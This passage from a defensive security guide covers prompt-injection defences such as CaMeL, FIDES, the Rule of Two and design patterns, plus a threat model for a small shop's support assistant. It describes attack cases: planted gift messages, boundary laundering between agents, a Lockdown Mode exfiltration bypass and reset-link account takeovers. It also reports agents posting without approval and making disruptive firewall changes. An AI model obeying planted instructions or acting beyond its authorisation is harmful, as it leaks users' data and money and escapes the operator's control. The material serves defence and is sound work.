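Narrow tools and confirmation prompts limit what a misled model can do, but the model still reads untrusted text and chooses actions in the same step. A developer can separate reading from choosing actions, so that untrusted text can affect what a summary contains but not which tools run.

### Two rules of thumb

Two short rules help a developer decide when an assistant needs such a design. Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) sets out the three conditions behind the leaks described earlier. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three similar conditions and allows an agent to meet at most two of them in one session.

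| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | An attacker's text or images can reach the model | The agent can process untrustworthy inputs |
| Access | It can read private data | It can reach sensitive systems or private data |
| Effects | It can communicate externally in a way that could carry data out | It can change state or communicate externally |
| If all three apply | Remove one | Remove one, or have a person or another reliable check supervise the agent |

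The trifecta and the Rule of Two differ most on attacks that steal no data, such as a stranger's gift message that triggers a refund. Only the Rule of Two covers this attack, because the payment system is sensitive and a refund changes state.

Meta gives the example of a travel assistant that searches the web and has access to the user's private details. To restrict the third condition, a person confirms every booking, and the assistant opens only web addresses from trusted sources, never ones it composed itself. An agent can also change its configuration during a session. It might browse the web without private data, then gain access to internal systems after the software permanently disables its outside communication.

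According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), Meta's diagram of the rule labels every overlap of two conditions "Safe" and only the center "Danger". However, two conditions can be enough for harm. Suppose the shop's assistant can read orders but can't change anything or send messages, and get_order has no access check. Victor can then type Maya's order number and read her address in the reply, without needing an outside channel.

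Suppose an assistant has no private data but posts public answers to product reviews. A hostile review could make it publish a link to a scam. Meta could reply that the shop's public page is a sensitive system, but the rule would then cover this case only if the developer had thought to classify the page that way. Meta also acknowledges that its rule does not cover excessive privileges or an agent's own mistakes, and that a design can satisfy it and still fail, so "safe" is too strong a word for a design that meets only two of the three conditions.

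The rule is also hard for a public support assistant to satisfy. Anyone can open the chat, so the first condition always holds, and an assistant that issues refunds needs both of the others. The shop therefore has to supervise the assistant or use a design that gives untrusted text less influence.

### Six design patterns

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from a stricter principle than Meta's, that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer this guarantee while it relies on the current kind of language model, so their six patterns restrict an agent to particular kinds of task.

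| Pattern | What it forbids | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Returning the result of an action to the model | The model can't react to results, and requests that nobody anticipated fail |
| Plan then execute | Changing the list of tool calls after reading a tool result | The plan can't adapt, and planted text can still alter what a call contains |
| Map-reduce | Letting the model that reads one document see the others, use harmful tools or return free text | Only some tasks can be split up this way |
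| Dual LLM | Showing untrusted text to the model that has tools, or giving tools to the model that reads it | The planning model works without seeing the content, and planted text can still corrupt values |
| Code then execute | Changing the program once it is running on untrusted data | The model must write a correct program in advance, and values can still be corrupted |
| Context minimization | Keeping the customer's wording in the model's input after turning it into a query | The reply can't respond to details that the query left out |

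In the action-selector pattern, the model chooses actions from a fixed list. For example, when a customer asks about a password, the model selects "send the customer to the settings page". Text planted in a database can't influence the model because the model never reads it.

Plan-then-execute gives more freedom. If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the boss, the model first commits to two calls, reading the calendar and sending an email to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can change the email's contents. The pattern is also weak when the planned tools are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only a search command and a move command. An attacker could still use those commands to find sensitive files and copy them to a public drive.

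Map-reduce suits the lamp shop's wholesale inquiries. A separate model call reads each inquiry and must label it "order", "complaint" or "other", and ordinary code counts the labels. A hostile inquiry can cause the model to mislabel it but can't affect how the others are sorted.

Context minimization is the only one of the six designs that defends against the person in the chat. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to extract a large discount, the model turns the request into a database query. The software deletes the customer's message before the model writes its reply, so the text about the discount can't affect the quote.

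One of the paper's case studies is a furniture retailer's support chatbot that can file returns and cancel orders. An attacker can get past a filter that admits only questions about furniture by putting a permitted question and a forbidden one in the same message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest matching each message to a list of approved requests, or minimizing the context. They consider the retailer's own information fairly safe because they assume it contains no product reviews. That assumption doesn't always hold for real shops, some of whose chatbots have repeated customer reviews.

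### CaMeL on one request

Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. The planning model never reads a hostile email, but it may ask a second model to find an address in that email. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that planted text can make the second model return the attacker's address, and the planner then sends a confidential document to that address. They tried to close this gap with a system called CaMeL.

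Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, works through an example in which a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder of tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles it like this:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program with three steps, which fetch the latest email, extract Bob's address from it and send the reminder there.
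2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time. It fetches the email and records that the content came from an outside source. The privileged model doesn't see the result.
3. The interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model that has no tools. This model must return something in the form of an email address. If the email contains planted instructions, the address may be the attacker's.
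4. The interpreter records that the address was derived from the email, so the address has the same untrusted origin.
5. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter checks a policy for the email tool. If the address is one the user already trusts, it sends the message. If not, it can ask the user.

CaMeL implements the capabilities discussed earlier as labels that record where a value came from and who may read it. An attacker who controls the email can corrupt the address but can't add a step that searches the mailbox. If the program contains a choice, such as "if the meeting is tomorrow, send a reminder", the email can influence which branch runs, but both branches were already in the program. Security engineers call this property control-flow integrity.

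### How well CaMeL works

The 2025 CaMeL paper says the design "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the early test environment mentioned above. That claim covers only one benchmark, and later tests by other groups give a better idea of the tradeoff.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) extended AgentDojo to systems in which a lead agent delegates work to specialized ones. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately. The researchers set no security policies, so the improvement came only from fixing the plan in advance. One of the researchers also worked on CaMeL itself.

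*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defenses of this kind, used five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. In nine pairings of a model with either CaMeL or a system called DRIFT, attacks succeeded at most 6.4% of the time. Without an attack, those agents completed only 26% to 67% of their tasks, depending on the model and the defense.

The multi-agent test also exposed a serious flaw that the 0.2% figure does not reflect. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system from three CaMeL agents: a lead agent, one that queried a database and one that sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

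The first two agents correctly treated the planted text as data and kept it from their planning models. But the lead agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated everything in that request as trusted instructions from its user. The messaging agent's planning model read the planted text and added an email to the attacker, so the applicants' data left the company even though every agent had followed CaMeL's rules.

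The researchers call this "boundary laundering". They also argue formally that it is possible in any such system with two or more agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, given a mild assumption about what users can ask for. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so the receiving planner never reads the data. No attack on the benchmark succeeded against it. It completed fewer tasks than the other versions, though the loss was modest with the strongest models.

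The benchmark's attacks almost never worked, but an attack built for the flaw did, which is a reason not to treat a success rate near zero as a guarantee. The finding also applies to products that connect several agents, such as ServiceNow's, where a support ticket led one agent to recruit others.

Another possible weakness of CaMeL is its programming language, a restricted form of Python chosen because models write Python well. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that Python's error handling and flexible data types make it hard to prove where information can flow, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

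### Information-flow control

CaMeL fixes its plan before it reads anything, which is awkward for support work because the right action often depends on what the order record contains. Information-flow control lets an agent plan as it goes. It attaches labels to data, copies them to anything derived from that data, and checks them before each tool call.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a system of this kind from Microsoft called FIDES. It uses two kinds of label. An integrity label records whether data is trusted or could have come from an attacker. A confidentiality label records who may read it. When the software combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

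- integrity: trusted only if both sources are trusted
- permitted readers: readers of the first source ∩ readers of the second source

Two policies cover most attacks. The first allows a consequential tool call only if the decision to make it was based on trusted data. The second allows a tool to send data only if every recipient is among the data's permitted readers.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post about putting these ideas into products, gives an example of the second policy. Alex asks an agent to answer his unread email. Priya has sent him early sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the software stops it from replying to Marco on its own. No attacker is involved, but a model trying to be helpful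 could easily have sent Marco the figures.

The first policy can be too strict. Suppose get_order returns Maya's whole order as one piece of text, including a gift message written by a stranger. The message makes the whole text untrusted, along with everything the model decides after reading it, so the software refuses the refund she is owed. The developer can fix this by labeling each field separately.

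| Field of the order | Integrity | What the model sees |
|---|---|---|
| Order number | Trusted | 4417 |
| Amount | Trusted | $38 |
| Delivery date | Trusted | Tuesday |
| Gift message | Untrusted | A placeholder, such as "message 1" |

FIDES hides a field behind a placeholder only if reading the field would make the model's input less trusted or more confidential. The model can still pass the placeholder to a tool, for example to print the hidden message on a card. If it needs information about the content, it can query a quarantined model.

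The quarantined model's answer is also untrusted, but the developer can restrict its form. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, which is too little to hold a planted instruction. A FIDES policy can therefore let a consequential action depend on a yes-or-no answer while rejecting free text. For example, when an assistant sets up meetings from a user's email, the planning model receives only a yes-or-no answer about whether an email requests a meeting. The details go from the quarantined model to the calendar tool without the planning model reading them.

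### What FIDES prevented and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using one of the benchmark's strongest attacks. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its policies, and none against FIDES with them.

The zero is less surprising than it looks because the researchers knew in advance where every attack would appear. AgentDojo has no integrity labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A shop has to decide for itself which fields a stranger could have written.

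Tasks completed without an attack show the cost:

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasize that FIDES completes 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent with the same policies but no placeholders. However, average task completion across the four settings falls from about 84% with the undefended agent to 50% with FIDES.

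Some of the lost tasks were ones the policies are supposed to block, such as reading a bill from a file and making the payment it specifies. Others failed because GPT-4o mixed up the placeholders. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, raised FIDES's completion rate in the travel tasks from 41% to 68%, so there should be fewer failures as models improve, but those caused by the policies will remain.

Hiding data can also lead to bad decisions that no policy forbids. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden behind placeholders, so the model judged by the amounts alone, treated a large transaction as suspicious and changed the password. The policies allowed this because the amounts were trusted.

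### From research to products

Microsoft now ships FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, and announced it in May in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). The announcement gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. A stranger's report tells the agent to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a public comment. The agent is allowed to read the file, but because the contents are private, FIDES blocks the comment and can ask a person to decide.

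FIDES treats unlabeled tool output as trusted and public by default. If the lamp shop's developer adds a tool for reading wholesale inquiries and forgets the label, every inquiry reaches the model as trusted data, and FIDES gives no protection against it. Microsoft is considering a stricter default and has asked developers for their views. Treating unlabeled data as untrusted would break more agents at first, but developers would notice the problem, whereas the current default fails silently.

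GitHub's command-line coding assistant also has experimental support, but users must switch it on and it covers only some tools. GitHub's connector for outside agents can label content from public projects as untrusted and content from private projects as trusted. The trusted label would be wrong for a company whose staff paste customers' messages into private bug reports. Microsoft also reports that GitHub's agentic workflows use similar labels to control information flow. Those workflows are the closest of these examples to routine use, but none of the examples is a customer support assistant.

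The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes two newer systems for finer tracking. NeuroTaint follows untrusted influence through both models and ordinary code, and Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive arguments of a tool call. More precise tracking could recover some of the lost tasks, because FIDES assumes that everything in a model's input influenced all of its output.

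### Restricting the ways out

A simpler approach lets the model read private data and hostile text together but limits where data can go. Those limits are hard to enforce in a large product, as the repeated leaks from Salesforce and Microsoft showed.

The lamp shop's product is small enough to restrict in three places. The chat window can display plain text and no images, and build links itself from a fixed list of help articles, so the model supplies only an article number. The assistant then can't link to a manufacturer's manual unless an employee has added it to the list. The email tool can take a customer number instead of an address, so messages go only to the address on file. The servers that run the tools can block all network traffic, including the domain-name lookups that SalesBleed exploited, except connections to the order database, the payment company and the mail service.

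In June 2026, OpenAI offered ChatGPT users a restriction of this kind called Lockdown Mode. This optional setting limits outbound network requests, so planted instructions have fewer ways to send a conversation to an attacker. The Hacker News reported on November 5 that Check Point researchers had found a way around it (*Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction*, 2026).

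The flaw was in a feature that displays web pages inside a conversation. ChatGPT ran these pages in a sandbox, an isolated area that can't reach the user's data or contact outside servers without consent. But a page could open a pop-up window from a second frame nested inside it, and the restrictions did not apply to that window. An attacker could use a crafted prompt, a shared chat or a customized version of ChatGPT to send conversations out this way. In the desktop app, the victim didn't have to click anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18.

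The Hacker News describes another flaw in the same feature, found by Parameter Labs, that let an attacker take over an account if the victim opened a shared conversation and clicked the preview once. Both flaws were in how the application displayed web pages, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have removed them.

Lockdown Mode can still be worth using because it closes the simpler routes, and this attack required a bug that OpenAI has since fixed. But a restriction built into a large application works only if every feature that can open a window or load a page enforces it. A network rule outside the application is harder to get around, at least for traffic from the company's own servers, but it can't control what a customer's browser does. The chat window therefore needs its own restrictions.

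### What isolation does not fix

All these designs rely on a correct decision about whose instructions to trust. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages are trusted, and CaMeL makes its plan from the user's request. This suits Ines, an employee who asks about a stranger's inquiry, but not a public help desk, where the stranger may be the user.

In the attack on Instagram, the attacker asked Meta's assistant to send a reset link to an address he supplied. CaMeL would have treated this as the trusted request, planned a single call and run it. No value in the call came from an untrusted document, so a policy about the origin of data would not have blocked it. A policy that compared the address with the one on the account would have stopped the attack, but Meta's system lacked that check, which works just as well without CaMeL.

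OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that credentials may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions someone has authorized. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues rely on authentication, or on a rule that confines each session to one customer's data, to protect other customers' orders.

Victor is a different problem, because he is logged in and asks for a refund on his own order. If the shop labels his messages as trusted, his false story about a broken lamp counts as a legitimate reason. If it labels them as untrusted, the policy on consequential actions blocks both his refund and Maya's. The labels record where a claim came from, and both claims came from customers. The shop still needs refund limits, its own records and occasional staff review.

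Even a correctly labeled system can have a bad policy. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to write security policies and keep them up to date. The exception for short answers shows how a reasonable policy can go wrong. Letting a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text trigger a calendar entry does little harm. Suppose the shop applies the same exception to refunds and has a quarantined model read each complaint and answer whether the lamp arrived broken. The answer is a single bit, too small to contain an instruction, but a "yes" is enough to get Victor his refund.

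## Building a threat model for a support assistant

Narrow tools, confirmation and isolation each stop some attacks, miss others and interfere with some legitimate work. A shop can't apply all of them to everything, so it has to decide which tools need which controls. A threat model is one way to decide, and the shop should do this before customers start using the chat.

Suppose the lamp shop has built its assistant but has not launched it or made any of the changes proposed above. Anyone can open the chat without logging in, because some people need help with a lost password. The tools accept whatever order number, account or new address the model supplies, and they all run on shared service accounts. The system prompt tells the model to work only on the customer's own orders and to give refunds only for damage within thirty days. The payment company accepts refunds of up to $2,000 under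 the shop's key.

### Assets, tools and credentials

The shop starts with what it could lose, then records which tool reaches it and what the credential behind that tool allows.

| Asset | Tool that reaches it | Credential | What the credential allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' addresses and orders | get_order | Order database account | Reading every order |
| The shop's money | issue_refund | Payment key | Refunds of up to $2,000 on any order |
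| Control of accounts | change_email | Account service login | Editing any account |
| Control of accounts | send_reset_link | Account service login and mail key | Creating a reset link for any account, and sending any text to any address |
| The model budget | None, since every message costs money | Key for the model company | Use up to the spending limit |

The last column has to cover everything the credential permits, which may be far more than the builder wanted it for. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives an example from Muse, a consumer agent that Meta launched in September. On an Android phone, testers got Muse to read messages in Signal, an encrypted messaging app, without using Meta's own tool for connecting apps. Muse had permission to see the phone's notifications, which contained the messages. The shop's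 mail key is similar, because the builder wanted it only for reset links.

The budget for running the model is easy to forget because no tool has access to it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list "denial-of-wallet" attacks, which run up the operator's bill, among the threats to a service's availability.

The assistant's answers and the shop's records of what the assistant did are also assets, though neither has a credential. Customers rely on the answers, so a wrong one can do harm without a tool call. The shop relies on the records when, for example, a customer disputes a refund.

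### Data flows and trust boundaries

Next the shop writes down how data moves:

1. The customer's browser sends a message to the orchestrator, with a session value if she has logged in.
2. The orchestrator sends the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the conversation to the model company.
3. The model returns a reply or a tool call.
4. For get_order, the orchestrator queries the order database, and the record comes back with any gift message in it.
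5. For issue_refund, the orchestrator sends a request to the payment company.
6. For the other two privileged tools, the orchestrator asks the account service to change an address, or to create a reset link that the mail service then sends.
7. The orchestrator sends the reply to the browser.

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties that the shop trusts to different degrees. At each one, the shop asks what the receiving side checks. In step 5, it checks the payment key and the $2,000 limit. In step 6, it checks only the shop's own credential, which is the same no matter who is chatting.

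The boundary in step 1, where a stranger's browser reaches the shop's server, is obvious. Step 3 is also a boundary, since anyone whose text is in the model's input may have influenced the tool call. Step 4 is easier to miss because the record comes from the shop's own database, but it is a boundary too because a stranger may have written the gift message.

David C passes on a simple rule for step 3, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would mean the assistant couldn't refund Maya whenever a friend had written a gift message on the order. The shop can follow the rule and still give her the refund if get_order leaves out the gift message, which isn't needed for a refund.

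### Five actors

| Actor | What they control | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Whatever they type into the chat | Victor invents a broken lamp, or a thief names Maya's account |
| Outsider writing content | Text that the assistant reads later | Somebody sends Maya a lamp with instructions in the gift message |
| Tool supplier | Code the shop installs and services it rents | An employee of the mail company reads reset links |
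| Careless builder | Tools, credentials and settings | A developer gives get_order an account that can also edit orders |
| The assistant, with no attacker | The choice of tool, its arguments and the reply | It refunds the wrong one of Maya's two orders |

The lamp shop can check this list against published ones. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe seven attacker models. One attacker submits many queries and adjusts them based on the responses, as Victor will if his first story fails. Others can corrupt training data or a model's files. The shop buys its model as a service and can do little about these attacks, so it records them as risks it accepts from its supplier.

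Deng and colleagues use three attacker profiles: someone who controls outside content, someone who tampers with the software supply chain, and an authorized user who tries to break into other users' data. They also cite an audit that found security vulnerabilities in about 26% of community-contributed agent tools, so a supplier can endanger the shop without any bad intent.

Both lists contain only adversaries. Goel instead assumes an agent that is "benign but fallible" and can misread a request even when no one is trying to mislead it. This assumption covers the last row of the table.

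### Harm without an attacker

The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* (March 2026) describes an incident involving an in-house agent at Meta, based on internal messages and an incident report. An engineer used the agent to analyze a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum, and the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval.

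Another employee followed the advice, which was partly wrong. For almost two hours, engineers could view sensitive company and user data they weren't authorized to see, according to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*. Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale. It confirmed the incident to The Information but said that "no user data was mishandled".

The word "rogue" in the headlines overstates what the agent did, because a person made the change that exposed the data. The agent did act, however, by posting without the engineer's approval to a forum where engineers look for instructions. Meta's spokesperson understated this when telling The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* notes that the post was labelled as AI-generated,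 but the colleague followed it anyway.

In an inventory of tools, posting to a forum would look about as harmless as search_help. But people may act on what the assistant says, so the lamp shop's table needs a row for its words. If the assistant wrongly tells Ines that a customer has returned a lamp and she pays him, the shop loses the money without any call to issue_refund. At Meta, requiring approval before posting would have helped. Requiring a second reviewer for any change that widens access to data might have helped more, because it would also guard against bad advice from human colleagues.

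Deng and colleagues asked OpenClaw for a basic security diagnosis, and it changed firewall settings and restarted services until nobody could reach the system, although each step looked reasonable by itself. In the shop, Maya might ask why she can't log in, and the assistant might try to fix the problem by replacing her email address. A tool that requires her approval for the change would stop this mistake as effectively as it stops a thief.

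It is sometimes hard to tell whether an assistant leaked real data or made it up. One Meta employee reported that Muse had sent him balances for two bank accounts, though he had never discussed banking with it. Meta said that the model had made up many such messages and that the company had already dealt with them. Reuters could not determine whether the data was real, The Straits Times reports. If a customer tells the lamp shop that the assistant gave her a stranger's address, the shop can find out what happened only if it kept a record of what get_order returned.

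### From paths to controls

To find the paths to harm, the shop can begin with the worst outcome and work backward. David C suggests how bad to assume it is: as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the tools. For the takeover of Maya's account, the paths look like this:

- A stranger in the chat names her account. The assistant runs change_email with the stranger's address, and then send_reset_link.
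- An outsider's gift message reaches the model while Maya is chatting, and leads to the same two calls.
- A thief who already has her password logs in as her and asks for the change.
- Somebody who can read mail at the supplier that sends reset links requests one for her account and uses it first.

The first three paths all depend on change_email, so that is the call to block. Blocking only send_reset_link would leave them open, because the website's "forgot password" button sends a link to whatever address is on the account. The last path doesn't need change_email, and the thief could just as easily use a link requested with that button, so it is a problem for the whole shop, not only the assistant. Repeating this analysis for refunds, addresses and advice produces the table the shop needs.

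| Tool | Worst action | Who can trigger it | Existing check | Added control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| search_help | Leads to wrong wiring advice that injures somebody | Careless builder, or the assistant misreading a page | Staff write the pages | For wiring, show the page itself, with no summary |
| get_order | Reveals a stranger's address | Any customer, or the assistant after a mistyped number | System prompt | Code compares the order with the login session, and gift messages stay out |
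| issue_refund | Pays $2,000 that the shop doesn't owe | Lying customer, outsider's text, or the assistant choosing the wrong order | System prompt and the $2,000 limit | Customer's own orders only, $50 limit on automatic refunds, staff review above it |
| change_email | Gives any account to an attacker | Anyone in the chat, or outsider's text | System prompt | Account from the session, confirmed addresses only, approval from a registered device |
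| send_reset_link | Completes a takeover after change_email | Anyone in the chat, or outsider's text | Link goes to the address on file | Remove the tool and point to the login page |
| None (the reply) | Makes a false promise or gives staff false information | The assistant, or outsider's text | A notice that AI can be wrong | Show the payment company's confirmation, and have staff check records before they act |

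Three of the six existing checks consist partly or wholly of the system prompt, which is not an access check. The last row is also more plausible than it may look. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) mentions chatbots that invented company policies, which in some cases led to lawsuits.

Deleting send_reset_link takes less work than any other control in the table. Deletion alone doesn't prevent a takeover, but it means the assistant no longer needs the mail key. The assistant can instead tell users where to find the reset button on the login page.

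### Estimating what remains

The shop can now put numbers on the refund row. The following figures are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Each month 100 hostile users make 10 attempts each, and each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success. By the repeated-attempt formula given earlier, the number who succeed at least once is

100 × (1 − 0.98^10) ≈ 18

Suppose also that each of them stops after one refund, and that it is always as large as the limit allows.

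| Assumption | Users who succeed | Monthly loss, $2,000 limit | Monthly loss, $50 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% success per attempt | 18 | $36,000 | $900 |
| 0.2% success per attempt | 2 | $4,000 | $100 |
| One wording works for everyone | 100 | $200,000 | $5,000 |

Lowering the limit to $50 saves more money than switching to a model that resists ten times as well. It also reduces losses in the bottom row, where hostile users share a wording that always works, so the model's average resistance makes no difference.

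The shop knows the limit because it sets it, but it doesn't know how often attacks will succeed, and published results don't settle that. Goel's agent, running on GPT-5.1 without defenses, behaved unsafely in nine of ten runs when a file contained planted instructions. OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of automated direct attacks.

The $900 estimate is too optimistic because it leaves out false claims above $50. Hostile users will send some of those too, and the new rule passes them to staff. If each of the 100 users also sends one false $2,000 claim, the lower limit saves money only if staff approve 17 or fewer. Approving 18 would cost $36,000, equal to the assistant's losses under the old limit. Reviewers need to see the order and delivery records, and a limit on each customer's yearly total would also help.

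The change_email tool has no amount to limit, since an attacker who succeeds gets the whole account. If the same assumptions hold for naming somebody else's account, attackers take over about 18 accounts a month through the original tool. Cutting the success rate to 0.2% per attempt lowers that to about two. But if each attacker then makes 100 attempts instead of 10, the total returns to about 18, because 1 − 0.998^100 is also about 18%.

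When the orchestrator takes the account from the login session, as in the redesign described earlier, the call has no field for another customer's account. As long as the session code works, no accounts are lost this way, regardless of the success rate or number of attempts. Defending against the gift message and the stolen password requires the other two controls in that row of the table.

After these changes, the shop should still expect small false claims, some large ones that get past staff, wrong advice, and thefts by people who have both a customer's password and device. It should record these as accepted risks, along with who accepted each one.

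### Which framework to use

Security engineers have several frameworks for this work. They differ mainly in the question they start from.

| Framework | What it asks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Which of six kinds of threat apply to each part of the data flow? | Honest errors, and text that is authentic but contains instructions |
| Attack trees | How could an attacker reach this goal? | Goals that nobody thought of, and harm without an attacker |
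| MAESTRO | What can go wrong in each layer of an AI agent system, and between layers? | Business rules, such as who deserves a refund |
| MITRE ATLAS | Which known techniques against AI systems could an attacker use here? | Ordinary bugs in the surrounding software, and honest errors |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Does the system have any of ten common risks? | Anything particular to this shop's tools and data |

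STRIDE, which Microsoft developed in 1999, stands for spoofing (using a false identity), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. Asking about spoofing at step 1 of the shop's data flow points to the people who aren't logged in. The gift message fits these categories less well. Nobody tampered with it, since the database holds exactly what the sender wrote.

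Bruce Schneier popularized attack trees in the same year. The list of ways to take over Maya's account is a small attack tree, with the goal at the top and the paths as branches. Trees are good at showing how an attacker can combine a changed address with an ordinary password reset to take over an account. Examining one tool at a time could miss this combination.

The other three are about AI. MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2025, divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the other agents it works with. A company with one assistant and five tools doesn't need many of these layers. MAESTRO better suits a company whose agents recruit one another, as ServiceNow's did. ATLAS catalogs attackers' tactics and techniques. OWASP's list for agents, from December 2025, includes goal hijacking, tool misuse, and abuse of identity and privilege.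 It also covers cascading failures, so it is not limited to attacks.

There is little evidence about which framework finds the most threats. In a 2009 experiment by Opdahl and Sindre, students found more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases, which are short descriptions of how someone might abuse a system. In a 2015 experiment by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, master's students using STRIDE listed mostly valid threats but missed more than half of those they should have found. Both experiments used students and predate language models, so they don't show how well MAESTRO or ATLAS works. No well-known study compares all five on an AI assistant.

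The second result is a reason to use more than one framework. The lamp shop could ask the STRIDE questions at each trust boundary, draw an attack tree for each of the two or three worst outcomes, and then check OWASP's list and ATLAS for anything it missed. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that developers need to know which trust boundary failed and what authority the model had, as well as the attack's name. The shop can get the name from a checklist but has to work out the rest from its own data flows.

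### What governments advise

NIST mostly contributes vocabulary and process. Its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, last revised in 2025, defines terms for attacks and groups the defenses. Its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. Mapping is the closest to a threat model, though it also covers harm that involves no attacker. Neither document covers the design of individual tools, such as which argument a shop should remove from change_email.

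The Australian Cyber Security Centre published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. CISA and the National Security Agency in the US helped write it, as did agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance advises organizations to anticipate what could go wrong and to consider lower-risk solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value. Replacing send_reset_link with a pointer to the login page follows that advice.

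The UK's NCSC published a shorter version, which includes an instruction to threat-model the deployment. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC wants organisations to decide beforehand who owns the system, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. In a small shop, the developer who built the assistant may fill all five roles. That person is also the "careless builder" in the list of actors, so somebody else should at least approve the access.

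According to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026), in August the NCSC again urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for autonomous agents.

Unlike SQL injection, which a developer can fix, prompt injection stays an open risk in the shop's table even after the shop buys a filter or switches to a better model. The shop therefore has to limit what a successful attack can do. David C, who compares the two attacks, writes that if the remaining risk is intolerable, the task may not suit a language model.

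He also warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always reword an instruction, and against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. His larger worry is that companies now adding language models to their applications could repeat the history of SQL injection, this time with a flaw that has no complete fix. SQL injection attacks were first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. It took a decade of breaches to change the defaults.

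The limits on refunds and the session check in the shop's table are worth having even with a model that resists attacks well, and they take no more effort than they would with a weaker model. The table therefore still applies if this analysis is too pessimistic about the newest models, which resist far more attacks than those of 2025.

### Would the model have caught the two identity failures?

A threat model should at least find the failures that have already happened. So far, the table does this for the Instagram takeovers. In the send_reset_link row, the worst action is sending a link to an address the attacker chooses, and anyone who opens the chat can trigger it.

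An engineer can fill in the column for existing checks honestly and still be wrong. Meta's recovery system was supposed to compare the address with the one on the account, so an engineer would probably have written "code compares the addresses" and moved on. Asking whether anyone had seen the check refuse a wrong address on that exact path, rather than just whether a check existed, would have exposed the flaw. The shop should therefore require evidence for every entry in that column, such as a test that fails when somebody removes the check.

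For ServiceNow, the trust boundary to examine is where a message arrives from an outside chat program and the system must verify who sent it. ServiceNow relied on an email address, which other people can know. The inventory of credentials would have revealed a second weakness, since every customer shared one unchanging secret.

ServiceNow's customers could not have answered those questions, because the flaw was in the vendor's design. They could have asked which agents were active and found an example agent that nobody had chosen to offer. They could also have asked who answers the agent's request for approval, since in Costello's attack Costello answered it.

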